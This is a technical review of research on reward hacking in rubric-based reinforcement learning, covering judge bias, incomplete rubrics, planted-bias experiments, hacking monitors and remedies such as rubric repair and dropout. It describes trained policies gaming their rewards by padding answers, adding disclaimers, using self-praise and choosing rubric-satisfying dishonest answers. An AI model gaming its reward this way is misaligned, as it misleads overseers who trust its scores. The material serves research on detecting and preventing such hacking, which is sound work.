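Training made the answers more complete and nearly three times as long, but all three judges gave the trained model lower overall ratings on the medical test. The same pattern appeared in the other runs, and ratings fell further after training with the weak judge. In medicine, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

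Judging with the rubric and judging without it both produced a majority winner on 432 medical questions, and the winner was the same on 120 of them (27.8%). Chance would produce 26.6% agreement, given how often each method favoured the trained model. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is therefore about 0.02, so the choice made with the rubric was almost no help in predicting which answer the same judges would prefer without it. On HealthBench, kappa is 0.21, which is still low.

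Some of the fall in correctness comes from the judges' instructions, which base the rating on the number of errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5, and three or four errors earn a 3. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 60 contains three, so the longer answer gets a lower rating at the same error rate. The lower rating is reasonable because three false statements can do a patient more harm than one, but it doesn't show that training made the model's medical knowledge worse.

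*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found the second failure. The team trained the same base model on the same medical questions and most of the same science questions, but with a newer judge. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, without a rubric. The trained model won only 3.1% of the medical comparisons and 38.6% of the science ones. Its medical answers had grown from about 2,400 to 9,200 characters, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct had fallen from 46.6% to 25.5%.

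These preferences depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used the instructions from the Scale AI experiment for their main results and tried a different set on some models that they had trained with modified rewards. One of these models won 20.7% of its comparisons with the original model under the first set and 88.6% under the second. Its answers were almost three times as long as the original's, so the judge apparently penalizes length much less under the second set. Ryu and colleagues left the model trained with the ordinary rubric reward out of this check because it had already done badly, so it is unclear how much its 3.1% win rate depends on the instructions.

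The Scale AI instructions also list conciseness and relevance as qualities to rate, so even the judging "without a rubric" follows a kind of holistic rubric that penalises padding. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask physicians which complete answers they preferred. Their evidence shows that a rubric score and an overall judgement can point in opposite directions, but patients or doctors might not share the panel's overall judgement.

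### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics reward. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while an absence criterion requires the answer not to contain something, such as an error or invented information. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions into these classes.

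| What the criterion checks | Share of weight, medical rubrics | Share of weight, HealthBench | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that should appear | 70.6% | 48.9% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 18.6% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 8.6% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 7.8% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 14.7% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

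The last two columns are for the medical rubrics. Presence criteria, the first three rows, carry 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics and 76.1% in HealthBench. Absence criteria carry 8.6% and 22.5%, and the model could not classify the rest. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, and its share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The gain on presence criteria raised the score by about 13 points out of 100, and the loss on absence criteria lowered it by less than 0.2.

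The imbalance is understandable because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might mislead, ramble or exaggerate. The policy can also satisfy many presence criteria easily. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to the end of almost any medical answer.

This explanation fits the results, since a reward made up mostly of things to include should produce longer answers, which have more room for errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also followed individual questions through training. When an answer met more presence criteria than usual for that question, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Absence criteria had no such relation with length.

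But two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other. The original GRPO formula's bias towards longer answers may also have contributed to the growth in length. It can't be the whole explanation, since the same algorithm made medical answers 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one.

The results on HealthBench don't settle the question either. The overall rating fell less there (0.24 points compared with 1.02), and Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker effects they found on HealthBench consistent with its larger share of absence criteria. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see those rubrics, so the smaller fall must have another explanation, perhaps that answers lengthened less on HealthBench.

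To test this directly, Ryu and colleagues had a language model increase the weights of the absence criteria, then trained again. The new policy won 8.5% of its medical comparisons with the original, up from 3.1%. On HealthBench it did slightly worse, at 6.3% compared with 7.1%. Low weights on the existing absence criteria are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The result is still consistent with the idea that rubrics omit too many faults, because a heavier penalty for inventing eligibility rules does not discourage padding. Other changes to the reward have worked better.

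### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a judge-free way to tell when training has stopped helping. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, tests whether the policy writes the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 questions together with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The calculation uses the logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over the answer:

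gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, a gap of −0.4. If they are −0.6 and −0.5 at a later checkpoint, the gap has shrunk to −0.1. Rubric-guided answers are now almost as natural for the policy without the rubric as with it, which suggests that it has learned the rubrics' criteria. If it were learning phrases that only fool the judge, there would be no reason to expect its ordinary answers to become more like the rubric-guided ones.

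In each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely during training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not reveal the panel's earlier peak in the runs with weak judges.

In the two weak runs, the panel's scores for the rubric-guided answers stayed high during training, at 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine. If these answers had become worse, the gap could have closed for that reason alone, and the measure would be useless. The untrained policy scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score a trained policy achieved without reading it. The small model could already produce much of what the rubrics required and mainly lacked information about their criteria.

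For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The gap's peak is therefore a good stopping point, though missing it made little difference in these runs.

A developer also can't rely on it to detect an incomplete rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing through the final checkpoint, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. A policy can learn a rubric well while getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out.

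### Planting a known bias in the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer the weak judge's errors from its disagreements with other models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues instead added an error to the reward on purpose. One judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and a second checked it for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Answers with the feature received an extra 0.5, so an answer worth 0.6 received 1.1.

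Because the researchers know the bonus, they can subtract it and track the rubric score separately. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks, with one of four planted preferences in each run. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which the bonus and the feature had both become common. It also gives an odds ratio measured in the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well.

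| Planted preference | Task | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing phrases | Health | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| A fixed text structure | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy learns to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature is already common in good answers. A health answer that ends with kind wishes may well be a good one, so ordinary training reinforces the habit before the bonus becomes the main incentive. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took hundreds of steps to learn that it raised the reward. Six runs are limited evidence for this rule, but they suggest why a flawed judge can look safe in a short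 trial run.

How fast hacking spreads also depends on how reliably the policy can produce the feature being exploited. When the team asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the fixed structure. The fixed structure was also the only shortcut that spread slowly once hacking had begun.

The planted biases reduced the benefit of training. The untrained policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised its score to 47.4. Training with a preference for certain words raised it to 44.4, and training with a preference for friendly closings raised it to 43.2. Training with a preference for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

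This experiment gives stronger evidence than Scale AI's that a judge's bias causes the damage, because the researchers changed only the bonus. But it is also more artificial, since a real judge rarely gives such a large, regular bonus for a single phrase. The team used only one small policy. The supposedly unbiased score comes from another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose grades differed from those of two of the researchers by 0.095 on average in a small check. Since that model applies the same rubric, the experiment can't detect the second failure, an incomplete rubric.

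Wang and colleagues also used the planted biases to test an AI agent that investigates hacking. It can see the answers and total rewards in the training logs, but not the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a theory about what has changed and then searches the steps between them. The best version placed the start of hacking within the researchers' own range in four of the six runs and five or six steps too early in the other two. A simpler monitor that checked 16 fixed points, one at a time, failed to detect hacking in three runs. The agent doesn't need access to the policy's probabilities, but it has only been tested on conspicuous habits such as stock phrases and self-praise. Answers that gradually become more complete and less accurate would be much harder to recognise as hacking.

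## Attempts to make rubrics harder to exploit

The Scale AI experiment distinguished between a judge that gives undeserved credit and a rubric that leaves out something important. Developers can try to prevent either failure before training, by writing and testing better rubrics, or during training, by changing which criteria count. A remedy for one failure may not fix the other. For example, RULERS makes the judge cite evidence for its decisions, but it can't supply a missing criterion.

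### Splitting broad criteria

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how rubrics written by a language model affect a judge, GPT-4o, which had to choose the better of two answers. The better answer is the objectively correct one in JudgeBench and the one people preferred in PPE.

| What GPT-4o used | JudgeBench | PPE |
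|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Rubric refined by RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Shen and colleagues write that naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 13 points. Their figures show this drop, from 55.6% to 42.9%, only for rubrics written from the prompt alone. When the rubric writer had also read sample answers, accuracy rose by 11.2 points on JudgeBench but still fell slightly on PPE.

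The 42.9% is also below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties may explain part of this, because two similar answers can easily meet the same criteria, which lowers the judge's score if ties count as errors.

Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) starts with eight sample answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model reads them and proposes about seven criteria. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the fever question, "gives safety advice" might become separate criteria for naming the warning signs and saying how soon to seek care. RRD rejects a new criterion if it repeats an existing one, or if it favours the output of a small Llama model over that of GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejections, and the average rubric grows to about 20 criteria.

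Extra criteria help less when they overlap. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate. In the simplest case, where the errors of every pair of criteria have the same correlation ρ, the limit for m criteria is the same as for

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 criteria and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about three.

RRD therefore gives overlapping criteria less weight. The weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the criteria's scores and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third is uncorrelated with both, and all three have the same variance. The third gets a weight of 1 and the other two each get 1/√1.8 = 0.75, so the pair counts as 1.5 criteria instead of 2. On JudgeBench, these weights raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3%.

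Much of the gain on JudgeBench depends on the sample answers. When GPT-4o supplied all of them, accuracy was 62.3%. Gemini's answers probably contained correct solutions that the rubric writer could turn into criteria, much as the reference answers did in Rubrics as Rewards.

Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics to train small models on 4,000 real chatbot prompts. With RRD, Qwen3-4B's reward rose by 150% to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for other rubrics. These percentages aren't comparable, because each method measured the reward with its own rubric, and RRD searches for criteria that few answers meet, which leaves more room to improve. BiGGen Bench, which has its own criteria for each task, is a fairer test. The model scored 77.9 there before training, 79.2 after training with ordinary rubrics (written with sample answers) and 82.8 after training with RRD.

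RRD mainly addresses missing criteria. It improves a judge's agreement with human preferences on PPE. The models trained with it were evaluated using other rubrics, so the results can't show whether their answers got worse in ways that rubrics miss. On HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points in instruction following, 12.5 in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy.

### Rubrics for 110,000 prompts

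In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, first wrote criteria, given a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. A model then merged their lists, compared two of the best answers, and added criteria for what makes an answer exceptional, so that training could still improve strong policies. Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average.

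Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with rubrics from each stage of this process.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, prompt alone | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With sample answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models' criteria merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The best version of the model, which also imitated highly rated answers before reinforcement learning, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2.

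These results show that better rubrics produce higher scores, but not that the rubrics resist exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues found reward hacking in policies trained on RubricHub, and so did Rubric Dropout.

A rubric that Yang and colleagues reproduce from the collection suggests one reason. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would answer it, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Another requires the age range in a brief, direct statement. A policy can earn most of this reward by padding its answer.

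RubricHub also leaves out penalties. Training with only positive criteria scored 66.2 on HealthBench, compared with 63.2 when the rubrics also penalized mistakes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Leaving out negative criteria avoids those errors but removes a way to discourage faults. On 940 criteria, judges with at least 30 billion parameters agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.80. This test measures how well a judge applies the criteria, not whether the criteria are good, so a judge could do well on it while applying a flawed rubric like the one for nursemaid's elbow.

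### Testing rubrics on impossible tasks

Checking whether a rubric rewards a dishonest answer over an honest one can reveal a bad rubric before training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 tasks for which the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't support the requested conclusion. Each task includes a small set of documents and a certificate, hidden from the rubric writer, that lists which claims the documents support and which they don't.

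One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded 20 of 100 points for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. A second model, which could read the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents give no basis for an estimate, scored 36.

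Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if an attacking answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a checking model finds that the attacking answer violates the certificate. On 150 of the tasks, the rate of exploitation ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so sound rubrics are possible for them.

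Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the 45 hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Whether a rubric failed also depended partly on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that didn't.

The measured rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. Qin and colleagues gave three models the same rubrics, answers and scores from the hard tasks. Opus 5 found exploitation in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. A comparison with human labels showed agreement on 38 of 40 items, but 40 items is a small sample given how much the three rates differ. The 8% to 26% range, which relies on Opus 5, could therefore be too low.

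The test targets defects in the rubric, since the judge is supposed to follow it literally. The test involves no training, and the attacking model can read the rubric, which a policy normally can't, so the rates don't predict how often a policy would discover such answers.

### Repairing the defects that attacks reveal

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to improve the rubric. Its system, RubricArmor, prompts a model to write an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the task. In one example, a rubric for naming the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia.

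A judge first confirms that the answer gets full marks. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, then decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. PReMISE had used a similar repair, which had a modest effect on how often attacks succeeded.

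RubricArmor's repairs worked better when the attacking model wrote an actual bad answer than when it only described possible defects. With written answers, the repaired rubrics agreed with the correct labels on 77.1% of answer pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 71.7% with descriptions alone and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. The repairs mostly improved existing criteria, and on JudgeBench the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

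Yang and colleagues also compared RubricArmor with seven other methods, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table includes three of these methods, along with rubrics written from the prompt alone.

| Source of the rubric | Average of nine sets | Safety | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 70.1% | 89.9% | 74.7% |
| Rubric-ARM | 68.5% | 74.1% | 78.3% |
| RRD, equal weights | 72.1% | 80.9% | 69.7% |
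| Chasing the Tail | 74.0% | 88.4% | 72.4% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 91.6% | 78.7% |

RRD's gain is much smaller here than in its developers' tests, and it did worse than an ordinary rubric on safety. Its filter may be part of the reason, since Shen and colleagues warn that preferring a stronger model's answers can fail where people value caution or a refusal.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refines criteria until they distinguish between several very good answers. This addresses the lack of criteria at the top of the quality range, where a policy ends up if training goes well. The method needs extra model calls and a supply of strong answers. Two other teams have tested it, with different results. In the table, it beats rubrics written from the prompt alone by 3.9 points. Shen and colleagues compared it with rubrics whose writer had also seen sample answers, and found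 an advantage of 0.4 to 1.7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing good answers to the rubric writer.

Rubric-ARM (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge in alternation, so each can adapt to the other. In principle this addresses both failures, because the writer can learn to include what people care about and the judge can learn to apply it. The method requires labelled preferences and training two models. The comparison above probably understates its value, because the test paired its writer with GPT-4.1-mini instead of the judge it had trained with. In that test, the writer's rubrics did well on difficult chat but far worse than an ordinary rubric on safety, which suggests that the training didn't carry over to every subject.

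RubricArmor's advantage depends on which model writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. Switching from Gemini to GLM-5.1 helped far more than RubricArmor's repairs did. These tests gave half credit for ties, and rubrics written from the prompt alone scored well above 50%. This is consistent with ties having lowered the 42.9% that Shen and colleagues found.

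The team then trained three small models on 2,000 chatbot prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. AlpacaEval measures how often the model beat a reference model, adjusted for response length. The HealthBench figure averages five axes and isn't comparable with ordinary HealthBench scores.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 28.9% | 28.9 |
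| Prompt alone | 30.2% | 29.6 |
| Chasing the Tail | 31.9% | 30.0 |
| RubricArmor | 33.6% | 32.2 |

AlpacaEval matters most here because its judge compares whole answers without using the training rubrics, and its length adjustment makes it harder to win by padding. But the judge, GPT-4.1, is closely related to GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the training reward, and no people compared the answers. RubricArmor addresses missing and vague criteria. It requires several rounds of model calls for every prompt, but only once, before training. If the model that confirms defects makes the same mistake as the rubric, such as taking an absence of trials to mean zero probability, the defect will stay in the rubric.

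### Leaving out part of the rubric at each step

Even a repaired rubric gives the policy a fixed target. Rubric Dropout, by Yang and colleagues at Scale AI (a different team from RubricArmor's), changes the target at every training step by ignoring a random part of each rubric when it computes the reward. It always keeps at least three criteria. A stock phrase or row of headings that satisfies one generic criterion therefore earns that reward only on the steps when the criterion is kept.

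When criteria are dropped from a rubric, the same ones must be dropped for every answer to a prompt, because GRPO compares the answers with one another. Suppose a fever rubric awards 5 points for warning signs, 3 for dosing by weight, 2 for fluids and 2 for saying when to call back. The policy writes the same reply twice, covering only the warning signs and the dosing. If the judge grades one copy without the fluids criterion and the other without the warning signs criterion, the first scores 8/10 = 0.80 and the second scores 3/7 = 0.43. GRPO would then reinforce one copy and discourage the other, although they are identical. If the same criterion is dropped for both, they get the same score.

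Averaged over many random selections, dropout doesn't change which answers come out ahead before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but it makes some advantages less consistent. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, an answer that leads its group by 8 points on one criterion has a lead of either 8 or 0, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 4. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of eight criteria has the same average lead, but a standard deviation of only 1.4. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this slows the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion.

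The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. The scores are averages over training steps 400 to 600, after the stronger judge's scores had peaked. The training judge's scores are calculated by adding the published gap between the two judges to Claude's scores.

| Share dropped | HealthBench Hard, training judge | HealthBench Hard, stronger judge | ResearchQA, training judge | ResearchQA, stronger judge |
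|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 28.2% | 87.6% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 67.9% | 29.2% | 86.7% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 68.5% | 30.1% | 86.9% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the stronger judge's scores by 1 to 2 points on HealthBench Hard and 6 to 7 on ResearchQA. The training judge's scores did not rise, so a developer relying on those scores would see no reason to use dropout. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria reduced the stronger judge's score to 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

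The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medicine with 50% dropout. It scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, while the model trained without dropout scored 23.2%. A gain of 1 or 2 points is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between the two runs. The ResearchQA gain for the larger model is more convincing.

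Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping training without dropout at its peak would have produced a model scoring 67.5%, about 10 points above the later average with dropout. Finding that peak requires either a stronger judge, which here costs at least 20 times as much per token, or another warning signal, such as the self-internalization gap.

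Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because a trick can keep earning reward from whichever copy remains. With three copies and a 50% chance of dropping each, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. Yang and colleagues report that it improved on ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the repeated medical setting and is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. In that setting's earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 25.1% and ordinary dropout 26.2%.

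Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, and Block Dropout adds only a one-time grouping of the criteria. The method addresses judge error. The stronger judge, Claude, came from a different company than the training judge, which makes the comparison more independent, but it also graded with rubrics, and no people compared the answers. The results therefore can't show whether dropout helps when the rubric omits a criterion, and randomly removing criteria can't supply the missing one.

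### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Other methods generate new criteria during training. RARE replaces criteria once every sampled answer meets them, and it has some support from human readers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turns the differences into criteria. If the policy has started to pad its answers, the comparison can reveal the padding and a new criterion can penalise it.

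This method addresses missing criteria, including some that nobody could have predicted before training. It requires model calls throughout training, whereas RubricArmor runs its attacks only once. Yang and colleagues point out that such a method can react only to behaviour the policy has already produced. It may also miss a weakness that both policies share, because that weakness creates no difference between their answers. Neither RubricArmor nor Shen and colleagues included the method in their comparisons, so its gains were not independently checked there.

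DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model for long research answers, was trained with rubrics that evolve with the policy. Updating the rubrics is also meant to supply criteria that a fixed rubric lacks, but it adds work during training. The model's published scores are 50.2 on HealthBench and 74.3 on ResearchQA. When Li and colleagues tested it on other tasks, it scored 37.0 on WritingBench, compared with 55.9 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. This gap is consistent with DR Tulu's specialisation in research, but it is weak evidence about evolving rubrics because the two models differ in much more than their rewards.

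New criteria don't correct the judge, which can apply them as loosely as the old ones.
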